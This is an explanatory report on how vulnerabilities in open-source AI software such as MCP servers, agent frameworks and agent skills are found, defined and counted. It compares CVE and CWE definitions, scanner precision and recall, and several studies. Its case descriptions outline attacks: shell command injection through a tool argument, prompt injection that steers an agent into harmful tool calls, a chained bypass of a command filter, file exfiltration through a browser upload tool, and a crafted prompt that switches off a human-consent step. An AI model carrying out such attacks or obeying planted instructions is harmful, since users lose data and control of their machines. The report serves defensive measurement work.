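# Measuring vulnerabilities in open-source AI software: methods, definitions and comparability of results

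## Open-source AI software and how its flaws are found and recorded

Published figures for how much open-source AI software is vulnerable differ widely, even for the same kind of software. One example is MCP servers, which offer tools to an AI model through the Model Context Protocol. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners flag 96.89% of these servers as risky, while *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% contain exploitable vulnerabilities.

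The first figure comes from findings, which are unconfirmed scanner outputs. The second is extrapolated from a sample of flaws that the researchers checked by hand. Comparing the two figures requires knowing what the software is, how a flaw in it becomes a public record, and what each measurement method can detect.

### The software

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, reuse and change. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the open-source software around large language models (LLMs) into a data layer that stores and retrieves text, a model layer that trains and runs models, and an application layer that connects models to users and other programs. Vulnerability studies span these layers and mostly examine six kinds of software.

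| Kind | What it does | One way to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning libraries | Supply code for building and adapting models, such as Hugging Face's Transformers | Pass crafted input to a function that treats it as code |
| Inference engines | Load a trained model and answer requests to it, such as vLLM and Ollama | Send packed data that runs code when the engine unpacks it |
| Agent frameworks | Chain model calls together and let the model use tools, such as LangChain and AutoGPT | Plant text that steers the model into calling a tool with harmful arguments |
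| Model files | Hold a trained model, sometimes as a pickle file, a Python format for saved objects | Publish a pickle file that runs hidden code on loading |
| MCP servers | Give a model access to files, databases or outside services | Put an operating-system command inside a tool's argument |
| Agent skills | Tell an agent how to do a task, in written instructions and sometimes scripts | Include an install step that downloads and runs an attacker's script |

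The coding errors behind these attacks are mostly of familiar kinds. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, analysed 295 published vulnerability notices that mention LLM components and found no new class of implementation error. Code injection, command injection and unsafe unpacking of data were the most common, as they might be in any web software. But attackers may be able to reach these errors in a new way, because text that a model reads can become part of a command that a computer executes.

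### How one flaw entered the public record

The Framelink Figma MCP Server lets AI coding agents read designs from Figma, a design application. In July 2025 the security company Imperva reported a flaw in the server to its maintainers. According to Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*, the server first tries to fetch a design with an ordinary web request. If that fails, it retries with curl, a command-line download program. It inserts the web address into a line of text and passes that line to the shell, the operating system's command interpreter.

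Whoever calls the tool supplies part of that address. The shell runs any command inside `$( )` before the rest of the line, so a caller who supplies a file key of that form can run any command with the server's privileges. The published notice, which OSV's *GHSA-gxw4-4fc5-9gr5* (2025) reproduces, demonstrates this with a file key containing a harmless command that leaves a new file on the disk. An attacker can also induce the model to make the call through prompt injection, which means planting text worded as an instruction where the model will read it.

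Command injection in general is a weakness, which is a type of error. The community-run Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues these types, and MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* contains 944 of them. The specific instance in this product is a vulnerability. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* notes that a specific vulnerability receives a different kind of identifier once it is public, a CVE number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system. The finder requests the number from MITRE, which maintains the system, or from another organisation authorised to assign them. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the assigner can reserve a number while details are missing or reject the request, and a vendor that contests the flaw can have the entry marked as disputed.

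The process took three months for the Figma server. Imperva first wrote to the maintainers on 8 July 2025 and sent its full technical report on 16 July. The CVE number was reserved that same day, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53967* (2025). A public pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, exposed the details on 22 July. The maintainers merged a partial fix on 13 August and released a complete one, version 0.6.3, on 29 September. The GitHub advisory appeared the next day and the CVE entry on 8 October. Anyone could therefore read about the flaw in the project's repository for ten weeks before either database had an entry for it.

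A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability. The one on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, lists the affected package, the vulnerable versions (0.6.2 and earlier), the fixed version and a CWE type. GitHub separates advisories that its staff have reviewed from those it copies automatically from NVD. Its Dependabot service, which warns developers about vulnerable packages in their projects, sends alerts only for reviewed advisories.

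Most advisories also carry a score from 0 to 10 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and anything above that is "critical". NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes CVSS as a measure of severity, not risk. The score reflects how serious the effects of exploitation would be and how difficult it is, but not how likely anyone is to try.

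The Figma flaw has more than one score because it has more than one record. On 7 October 2025, after the fix was out, researchers at Trend's Zero Day Initiative reported a command injection in the same function. Zero Day Initiative's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives it a second number, CVE-2025-15061, and links to the existing GitHub advisory for the remedy. That advisory lists the flaw as CWE-77, command injection, with a score of 7.5. The first CVE entry lists it as CWE-420, "unprotected alternate channel", and OSV's *CVE-2025-53967* (2025) shows a score of 8.0 for it. The second CVE entry, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-15061* (2026), lists it as CWE-78, operating-system command injection, with a score of 9.8. A count of CVE numbers will probably include this flaw twice, and whether a count of critical vulnerabilities includes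 it depends on which record was used.

NIST, which runs the NVD, once aimed to even out such differences by adding its own weakness types, scores and product lists to every CVE. It stopped doing so in April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software in federal use and software it classes as critical. Many small AI packages will fall outside those groups, so studies of them will have to rely on the labels supplied by the original reporter.

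### Five ways of measuring

The least laborious approach is to mine advisories, which means searching the public databases, discarding irrelevant hits and classifying the rest. The discarding still takes effort. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 CVE records and kept 24 after applying filters designed for the ambiguity of the acronym "MCP". Shifat and colleagues judged that 33 of the 133 packages found by their keyword search had little to do with language models. The remaining entries are fairly solid evidence, since each describes a specific flaw in specific versions. But they cover only flaws that somebody found and disclosed, and they don't include a count of packages without any. Mining can therefore show which weaknesses are common among disclosed flaws, but measuring prevalence, the share of a stated population that has a flaw, requires other data as well.

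Dependency matching uses the same databases but starts from the software. A tool reads the list of packages that a project depends on and compares each version with the ranges in the advisories. For example, any project that lists the Figma server's package at version 0.6.2 or earlier is a match. The method works on thousands of projects at once and supplies the missing denominator, the number of projects checked. It cannot detect errors in a project's own code, and a match does not establish that the project uses the vulnerable part. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a reviewer checked every match and kept only those where the skill imports the vulnerable package when it runs. This ruled out development tools and packages that a skill lists but never loads. The reviewer kept 44.2% of the matches, and some of those skills may still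 never call the faulty function.

Static scanners look for new flaws by analysing source code without running it. Some use hand-written rules that describe a pattern, such as a shell command with a variable inside it, and report each place where the code matches. Rules work well when matching the pattern is enough to establish the flaw. When *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared a static scanner's findings on MCP servers with manual labels, 39 of 42 findings of unpinned dependencies (packages listed without a fixed version) were correct. Only 7 of 42 command injection findings were correct, because that flaw depends on whether a string actually reaches a shell, which is often unclear from the surface of the code.

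Other static scanners use a language model to look for flaws in the code. A model can use comments, names and the apparent purpose of a function, which a fixed pattern cannot, but it also tends to over-report. Oliveira and Fiser instructed their scanning agent not to list merely potential problems, but it still did. In some cases it reported that an attacker could write to a database through a tool that already permitted writing. Two further rounds of review by models removed some findings, but the researchers confirmed only 93 of the 438 they then examined by hand.

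Running the software gives more direct evidence. Researchers can install a program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attack it there, or they can send requests to servers that are already on the internet. If an injected command runs, that is strong evidence of a flaw. However, it can be hard to get the software running. Chen and colleagues built an automated system to install MCP servers and repair the ones that would not start, but got only a little over 37,000 of 64,611 ready for such tests. *Exposed by Design* (2026) probed live servers instead. It confirmed about 640 servers and fully audited 414, but of the 464 present in its third round, 193 were gone three days later. Such surveys also miss servers that run only on users' own machines.

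A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) tests scanner reports in a sandbox, and its unconfirmed count includes reports it could not test because the server lacked something it needed to run. A test can also never run the faulty line. The Figma server builds its curl command only after a first request fails, so a tester who sent valid requests over a working connection would see nothing wrong.

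The remaining method is manual audit, in which a person reads the code and, where possible, reproduces the attack. A reviewer can consider what a tool is for, who can reach it and whether an attacker would gain anything new. Because this is slow, reviewers of large collections usually look only at what a scanner has already flagged, so they don't find the flaws it missed. Human judgment is the usual standard for checking scanners, but reviewers agree more on some flaws than on others. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, a second researcher relabelled all 848 flagged code vulnerabilities. Agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For install commands that feed a download straight into a shell, it was 1.0.

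### Precision, recall and specificity

Three numbers describe how often a scanner is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 servers are flawed, and a scanner flags 40 of the flawed servers and 95 of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the scanner's findings that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). Recall, which some studies call sensitivity, is the share of real flaws that the scanner finds (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of sound items that the scanner does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%).

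A scanner with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 13.5% of servers as flawed when the true share is 5%. Sound servers outnumber flawed ones by nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging one sound server in ten produces 95 false alarms per 1,000 servers scanned, more than twice the 40 flawed servers that the scanner catches.

The scanner can also underestimate the share of flawed servers. If 500 of the 1,000 servers were flawed, the same scanner would flag 400 of them and 50 of the sound ones. It would report that 45% were flawed instead of 50%, and its precision would be 89%. A precision figure from one collection of software therefore does not apply to another in which flaws are rarer or more common, even if the scanner's detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

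All three numbers require reference labels, which are judgments that people make independently of the scanner. Precision can be measured by checking a sample of what the scanner flagged. Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to know about the flaws the scanner missed. One solution is to plant flaws. In *SkillAudit* (2026), experts inserted flaws into 29 agent skills, and the scanner recovered 90.9% of the 186 findings on their list, though planted flaws may be easier to spot than accidental ones. *After the Party* (2026) instead included in its manual check some agent skills that none of three scanners had flagged. Of that unflagged group, 24.16% warranted a flag, after weighting to represent the whole registry.

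## What counts as a vulnerability

Precision and recall depend on what reviewers count as a vulnerability when they assign the reference labels. The official definitions refer to a security policy as well as to the code, so two reviewers can agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is vulnerable.

### Official definitions

Organisations that assign CVE numbers must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules define a vulnerability in two ways. It is one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means reading, changing or blocking something without permission. It is also a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".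 An explicit policy might be a statement in the documentation that only logged-in users can read files. An implicit policy is one that users take for granted, for example that an image viewer won't delete their images.

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, also defines a vulnerability in terms of the violation of a security policy. CWE covers a broader category, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes as recurring weaknesses that can lead to vulnerabilities. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, lists 956 of them. Code can contain one of these weaknesses without anyone being able to exploit it.

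Some organisations that assign CVE numbers still quote an older definition that doesn't mention a security policy. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* and the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria* both describe a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic" that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. The older and newer definitions probably lead to the same decision in most cases, but they can lead to different ones when software is designed to do something dangerous.

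Under the current rules, if a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, the assigner should agree. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Assigners may not refuse a number solely because the product uses AI. If they can't decide after a reasonable effort whether an issue is a vulnerability, they should assign a number so that people can identify and discuss what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue. Because unresolved cases also get numbers, a CVE number is good but not conclusive evidence that a vulnerability exists.

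### Six things that reports call vulnerabilities

Published figures use the word for at least six different things.

| Kind | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness pattern | The code contains a type of error that CWE lists | A tool inserts a variable into a shell command |
| Scanner finding | A scanner or reviewer has judged that a flaw may be present | A rule flags that line of code |
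| Reachable flaw | Input that an attacker controls can get to the faulty code | The variable comes from a tool argument that nothing checks |
| Confirmed exploitable flaw | Somebody has produced the harmful effect | A tester's command creates a file on the server |
| Insecure configuration | The settings expose the software, whether or not its code has an error | The server accepts connections from any machine without a password |
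| Malicious content | The author meant to cause harm | A skill's install step sends the user's passwords to a stranger |

A study may count the same line of code as a weakness pattern, a scanner finding, a reachable flaw or a confirmed flaw, depending on how far it checks the code. Each stage of checking rules out some items, so a study that stops early will usually report more vulnerabilities than one that continues. A scanner can also flag code that has no flaw.

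Insecure configurations and malicious content don't belong to that sequence. A configuration problem can exist in software with no coding error, and the remedy may be to change a setting. The remedy for malicious content is to remove it. Under the CVE rules, general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, although an assigner may give a CVE number to a legitimate product that somebody has altered to include a backdoor. A CVE count would therefore exclude an agent skill written to steal passwords but could include a trusted skill that an attacker had taken over. Content that is able to do harm is not necessarily malicious, since a pickle file can run code when loaded and still be harmless.

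A total that combines these six things is hard to use because it doesn't show how many products need a patch, how many need different settings and how many should be taken down.

### How SCAN-MCP separates reports from confirmed findings

*Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026) keeps several of these stages separate. Its researchers built SCAN-MCP, a scanner for MCP servers. Between April and July 2025, they collected 17,972 project records from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces. After they removed unreachable links, projects that were not working MCP servers, servers without tools, and duplicates, 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools remained.

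SCAN-MCP first locates the function behind each tool and extracts the code that the function uses. A language model then marks where untrusted data enters and where data could do damage, such as a call that runs a command, and proposes paths from one to the other. Some paths stay inside a single tool, while others form a chain, in which one tool leaves a file or other state that a later tool relies on. Fixed checks discard chains that don't start from untrusted input, don't end in a dangerous operation or involve more than four tools.

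The study has three levels of output:

- **Candidate:** a path that has survived these checks. It is plausible from the code, but there is no evidence yet that an attack would work.
- **Reported finding:** a candidate for which the model has written a proof of concept. This gives the tool calls to make, the inputs to use and an effect to look for, such as a new file. Nobody has run it yet.
- **Confirmed finding:** a reported finding whose predicted effect an analyst has reproduced in an isolated virtual machine.

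SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings across the whole collection, 18,701 about single tools and 8,422 about chains. The average of 2.7 findings per server doesn't show what share of servers are vulnerable, because one server can have many findings. Several findings can also describe the same defect. The researchers grouped findings with the same server version, final tool and type of flaw, which left 25,511 groups, but they did not establish how many distinct defects these groups represent.

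To measure precision, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language. SCAN-MCP produced 150 reports on these servers, and analysts confirmed 124 (82.67%). They confirmed 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chain reports.

The study calculated a 95% confidence interval of 76.67% to 88.67% by repeatedly resampling the 150 reports, which treats them as independent. But the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and reports on the same server may well succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The sample also provides little evidence about big servers, because those with at least 50 tools account for 30.9% of chain reports in the full collection but none of the 20 in the sample.

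In one chain, a server has a tool that runs shell commands but rejects dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. A second tool writes files. An attacker can write a script containing the forbidden command and then use the first tool to run it, because that tool never checks the script's contents. For all 19 confirmed chains, the researchers also tried the last tool on its own, from the same starting state, and could not reproduce the effect. Reviewing one tool at a time would probably miss such flaws.

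### Five analysers on the same servers

The researchers ran four other analysers on the same 100 servers and applied the same sandbox test to the results. Semgrep is a static scanner that uses hand-written rules. AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent, uses a language model, and Cisco's mcp-scanner combines a model with analysis of how data moves through the code. The fourth was SCAN-MCP's main reasoning model, prompted to examine each repository without the rest of the system.

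| Analyser | Reported findings | Confirmed findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19.15% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.65% |
| mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 50.79% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.67% |

AI-Infra-Guard produced the most reports, but SCAN-MCP produced the most confirmed findings. A ranking of servers or marketplaces by raw report counts would therefore depend heavily on which scanner was used.

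The tools also made different errors. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that an attacker could not reach or that the surrounding code kept safe, so many of its reports were only weakness patterns. AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as information leaks. The language model on its own proposed chains between tools that shared no files or other data. The researchers ran mcp-scanner in a setting that checks whether each tool's behavior matches its description rather than looking for injection flaws, so its score of zero on two reports is not very informative.

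The size of SCAN-MCP's lead warrants some caution because its developers ran the comparison. Its reports are also probably easier for an analyst to confirm, since each includes steps and an expected effect, while a Semgrep report mainly points to a line of code.

SCAN-MCP also missed flaws, despite its high precision. Analysts confirmed 43 single-tool findings from AI-Infra-Guard that SCAN-MCP had missed, and 44 from the language model alone. Adding only those 44 to SCAN-MCP's own 105 gives at least 149 confirmed single-tool findings in the sample. SCAN-MCP's recall for single-tool flaws on these servers was therefore at most about 70%, and possibly much lower.

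Some findings were missing because the filters that kept precision high also removed them. When the researchers switched off these filters, which remove poorly supported proposals, the number of reports rose from 150 to 519 and the number of confirmed findings from 124 to 168. The filters had removed 325 reports that analysts could not confirm and 44 that they could.

### Why a confirmed effect may not settle the matter

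One confirmed chain involved a widely used server that lets an agent control a web browser. The agent opens the attacker's website, clicks its file-selection button, and uses the server's upload tool to select a sensitive file on the user's machine. In the sandbox, the file reached the attacker's site. The researchers reported this to the vendor, who at first considered it outside the project's declared security scope. About two weeks later, the vendor patched how the server handles upload paths.

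Both parties had the same facts about the server's behaviour. They differed over whether preventing that behaviour was the server's job. The case for treating this as a real question, and not just an excuse, runs as follows:

1. Software has a vulnerability only if someone can use it to break a security policy.
2. A security policy specifies who may do what, so the same behaviour can break one product's policy and comply with another's.
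3. A product's makers set its policy by declaring which users and inputs they trust. The line between what they trust and what they don't is the product's security boundary.
4. Whether a finding is a vulnerability therefore depends on the declared boundary, and not only on what the code does.

A definition could reject premise 1 and require only harm, as the older CVE definition does, but it would still depend on policy, because judging harm requires some idea of what should have happened. The alternative is reasonable, since a user whose files end up on a stranger's server has suffered a loss whatever the documentation promised. But when a tool deletes a file on request, the deletion is a loss of availability if a stranger made the request and not if the user did. The difference is who had permission, which is a matter of policy.

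Premise 2 seems hard to deny. For example, Oliveira and Fiser's scanning agent flagged database writes made through tools that already permitted writing.

Premise 3 is much weaker. Many products, particularly small ones, have no declared boundary, and the CVE definition also covers implicit policies. Reviewers then have to judge what users would reasonably expect, and they may disagree. Vendors also benefit from drawing the boundary narrowly. If a declaration were always decisive, a vendor could stop any flaw from counting as a vulnerability by adding a sentence to the documentation.

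The CVE rules partly guard against this. An assigner should accept a supplier's decision that a vulnerability exists, but no equivalent rule covers a denial. If a supplier that assigns its own CVE numbers declines to assign one for a publicly disclosed flaw, a higher body in the programme must decide. Under the rules, assigners should also treat default settings with surprising or poorly documented security effects as vulnerabilities.

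Whether a finding counts as a vulnerability depends on the security boundary that the makers declared or that users could reasonably expect. The browser vendor's patch is some evidence that the upload behaviour crossed such a boundary, but it isn't conclusive, because maintainers sometimes improve protections they never promised. Labels in a measurement study are comparable only if the reviewers assumed the same boundary.

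The CVE Program has started to ask for this kind of judgment from AI companies that find flaws at scale. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and human validation. The program also tells participants not to assign a CVE number when untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA suggested that project documentation, including security files, could help AI systems produce fewer false positives.

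Chris Nims of Capital One objected on practical grounds at the same forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. That is a good reason for maintainers to skip the debate, but researchers who want to report how many products are vulnerable still have to classify each finding one way or the other.

### Three hard cases

*Agent Smith in Action* includes a case study of a server built to run shell commands, whose command tool doesn't check its input. The study presents this as a high-impact flaw because it assumes the attacker is a remote user without special privileges who can call the server's tools and so gain control of somebody else's machine. If the only caller is the owner, running the server on a personal laptop, the tool gives away nothing new, because the owner could already run any command. The same code can therefore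 defensibly be labeled a vulnerability or not, depending on who is assumed to call it.

The CVE rules leave room for disagreement about the server that blocks `rm`, though it looks like an easier case because its makers have indicated that some commands are off limits. The rules advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A filter that never looks inside a script is arguably fundamentally ineffective, but one could also argue that lists of forbidden commands always have gaps and that no one should rely on them. SCAN-MCP's confirmed count includes this chain, which might not get a CVE number.

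Whether a server open to the network without a password counts as a vulnerability depends on how it came to be open. Under the CVE rules, if the server accepts anonymous connections by default and this allows direct exploitation, the default should be treated as a vulnerability. Assigners may, however, decide not to count defaults that are widely known and consistently documented. If an authorised user opened the server through a well-documented change, that should not be treated as a vulnerability. Some servers, such as one that provides public weather data, may not need a password at all.

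A survey of live servers, such as *Exposed by Design*, can show that a server answers without a password, but usually not whether the developer or the operator made that choice. Its results are therefore good evidence about exposure but weaker evidence about flaws in the products.

The criteria have also been changing. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) listed a topic for a future meeting: a proposed vote on allowing assigners to give CVE numbers to insecure default settings. The August 2026 rules added further guidance on these settings, and rule changes don't apply to existing records. A rise in the number of CVEs for insecure defaults could therefore partly reflect a change in what assigners accept.

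When a program includes a vulnerable library but never calls it, the vulnerability is real but belongs to the library. Under the CVE rules, a flaw in shared code gets one number, however many products contain it, and updating the library counts as a fix for that flaw, not as evidence of a new one in the product. If no input can reach the faulty function, an attacker can't exploit it, so the product is not vulnerable in any useful sense. It may become vulnerable if a later version starts to call the function. Saying that the product "contains a vulnerable component" is accurate and gives a reason to update, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the product "is vulnerable".

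If a library is safe when developers use it properly but several products use it unsafely, the rules instead require a separate CVE number for each product known to be vulnerable. Problems that look alike in a dependency list can therefore lead to one record or to dozens.

### Prompt injection that reaches a tool

Prompt injection is the hardest case, partly because it is unclear which component has the flaw. Suppose a model reads a web page containing hidden instructions and follows them, and a tool then sends a private file to the attacker. The tool executed the call the model generated, and the model followed text in its input, as it normally does. The application connected the two and let untrusted text influence a sensitive action.

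The CVE Program has moved towards placing the flaw in the application. In October 2025 its AI working group presented a draft guide on when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers, and prompt injection was one of the main topics. According to the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Participants also raised the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The August 2026 rules have no separate test for prompt injection, so the general definition applies. The rule about imperfect filters is probably relevant too, so getting past a filter that catches only some injected instructions would not by itself count as a vulnerability.

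MITRE's CWE treats prompt injection as an attack and lists the underlying weakness as *CWE-1427*. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. MITRE places the weakness under command injection and describes its consequences as "entirely contextual", since it might produce an offensive reply in one product and let an attacker run code in another.

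This entry doesn't cover everything that people call prompt injection. According to its notes, a different CWE type may be appropriate for jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its restrictions) or for products that build prompts from third-party sources they should not have trusted, as in the web page example above. Another MITRE entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check a model's output properly. If a model's output goes straight to a shell, an analyst could reasonably choose the entry for prompts, the one for outputs or the one for operating-system command injection.

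MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, notes that it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, and that many public reports ultimately come from ordinary software weaknesses. Counting records labelled CWE-1427 is therefore a poor way to measure how common prompt injection is. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, which lists the main risks in language model applications, takes the attacker's perspective. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is again first on the 2026 list, which ranks risks and does not count flawed products. Shifat and colleagues labelled the same advisories under both CWE and OWASP because each captures something the other omits.

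NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the clearest general position of any vendor, which its title summarises. Under Microsoft's published definition, which is not specific to AI, a vulnerability must be a weakness in software or hardware components, and the remedy will typically involve a change to the code. An application that fails to check a model's request before acting on it fits this description fairly well, but a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions does not.

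GitLab, the software development platform, has accepted a case of prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own product. The record in GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a type of discussion thread. The finder reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme. Because the thread was private, the boundary is easy to identify without a theory of how models should behave.

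The same is true of a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a collection of tools for AI agents. One tool runs Python code but first asks a person for consent. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could use a second tool, which runs other tools in batches, to pass along a setting that turned off the consent request. The code would then run on the agent's host without anyone's approval.

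The boundary is more implicit in a third record that GCVE reproduces. Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, loaded prompt templates from any project a user opened. A malicious project could replace the AI's instructions and, using other features, steal data or run commands. Users would probably not expect that just opening a project could do this. The record has two CWE labels, for prompt injection and for including functionality from an untrusted source.

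Cases with no privacy setting, consent step or obvious expectation are harder to classify. If a user has allowed an agent to send email and an injected instruction makes it send a message, the email tool has stayed within its permissions. Whether the tool, the application or neither has a vulnerability depends on who was supposed to decide which instructions the agent could trust.

To confirm a prompt injection vulnerability, MITRE recommends running the same test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and testing again whenever the model changes. An injection that works with one model may fail with the next, even if the server's code is the same. A study that scans only the server's code can show that untrusted text might reach a dangerous tool, but it can't establish how often a model would call that tool.

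## Counting published advisories and vulnerable dependencies

Researchers who count published advisories mostly don't have to decide what counts as a vulnerability, because a maintainer or CVE assigner has already decided. They still have to choose which advisories concern AI software and how to classify them, and these choices affect the totals and percentages.

### Building an advisory study

Shifat and colleagues document each step of their study, so it is a good one to follow.

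1. They chose a source, the GitHub Advisory Database. It leaves out flaws that appear only elsewhere, such as in a vendor's own notices.
2. They chose a date window, January 2025 to January 2026.
3. They searched the advisories for keywords, including general terms such as "llm", the names of companies and models, and products such as LangChain. This produced 295 advisories.
4. They listed the 133 packages that these advisories affect and sorted them by hand into three groups.
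5. They set aside the advisories for unrelated packages, which left 260, and drew a random sample of 100.
6. Two researchers independently labelled the sample using OWASP's 2025 list of risks in LLM applications. They measured how often they agreed and then settled their differences.

In the fourth step, a package counted as LLM-associated if it would lose its core purpose without LLM support. The middle group contains packages that work without LLMs but often appear alongside them, such as databases that store text as numbers.

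| Group | Packages | Advisories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-associated | 84 | 226 | vLLM, LangChain |
| Possibly LLM-associated | 16 | 34 | Milvus, n8n |
| Not LLM-associated | 33 | 35 | Wasmtime, Directus |

The 33 unrelated packages accounted for only 12% of the advisories. Without the manual sorting, the count of AI packages would have been a third too high and the count of AI advisories about an eighth too high.

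Agreement between the two labellers was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently. The gap probably arises because most OWASP categories don't apply to most advisories, so labellers often agree by leaving a category blank, and kappa gives less credit for this than AC1 does. Both values suggest that two people could apply the guideline consistently, but they don't show that the guideline defines the categories correctly.

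### Two descriptions of the same flaws

The CWE labels in the 295 advisories describe familiar coding errors. Code injection is the most common, with 24 appearances, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (unpacking untrusted data) with 22 each. The advisories contain 99 different error types, and none dominates. These counts include the 35 advisories for unrelated packages, but the 100 sampled advisories show much the same pattern.

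The OWASP labels, which cover only the sample, give a different picture:

| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Risk from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much autonomy or permission | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input manipulates the model's behaviour | 18 |

CWE and OWASP labels can both be correct for the same advisory because they describe different parts of an attack. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt influences the arguments that a model gives to a tool, and the application passes those arguments unchecked to an interface that executes them. A CWE label describes the unsafe execution. The OWASP labels describe what made it possible, which was prompt injection, poor handling of the model's output and excessive agency. Command injection is the CWE type that appears most often with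 the excessive agency label and also with the prompt injection label.

The OWASP percentages don't add up to 100 because 37 of the advisories have more than one label. Ten are labeled with both excessive agency and prompt injection, so these two categories together cover 28 advisories, not 38. Each category's share has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the sample can't show which is more common.

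The supply-chain category, at 44%, includes ordinary mistakes by a package's own developers, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers had tampered with 44% of the packages. Nine of the advisories in this category involve operating-system command injection and six involve missing authentication. Every advisory in the database concerns a package that other projects might install, so a broad reading of "supply chain" could cover nearly all of them.

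### Comparing advisory studies

Two other studies started from a list of projects and then looked for their flaws. Wang and colleagues selected 567 popular GitHub repositories and searched for flaws in them using public databases, reports from four security companies, and huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu selected three frameworks for running models locally and 89 popular applications built around LLMs, and collected every advisory on each project's GitHub security page.

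| | Shifat and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Gomez-Rangel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Keywords in advisories | Popular repositories | Popular applications and three frameworks |
| Period | January 2025 to January 2026 | January 2023 to October 2024 | Start of each project to June 2025 |
| Entries analysed | 295, of which 100 have OWASP labels | 529 | 50 |
| Main result | Injection and deserialization errors lead | 50.3% in the application layer, 42.7% in the model layer, 7.0% in the data layer | 21 advisories from applications, 29 from frameworks |

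Wang and colleagues began with 4,157 records. Removing older entries, unrelated projects and duplicates left 597, and manual review left 529. Agreement between their labellers rose from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.91 on a second batch, after a training session to clarify the categories. The filtering is harder to reconstruct than the labelling because, according to the published numbers, the filters removed all 342 entries from GitHub's database, yet 92 of them appear in the final total.

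Wang and colleagues place 5.3% of their vulnerabilities in software for serving models or running inference, while frameworks of this kind account for 58% of the advisories that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues collected. These shares are hard to compare because the second study left out most other kinds of AI infrastructure, such as training tools. A different choice of three frameworks could also have changed its result greatly, since one framework, vLLM, supplied 18 of the 50 advisories.

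The source of the records affects the count at least as much. AnythingLLM, an application for chatting with documents, has 49 vulnerabilities in the dataset of Wang and colleagues and two in the other study's, even though the other study covers a longer period. For ChuanhuChatGPT, the counts are 22 and one. The likely reason is that 397 of the 597 records that Wang and colleagues reviewed by hand came from huntr, which pays people to find vulnerabilities. Advisory counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws. Of the 89 applications in the other study, 79 had no advisories, which is weak evidence that they had no flaws.

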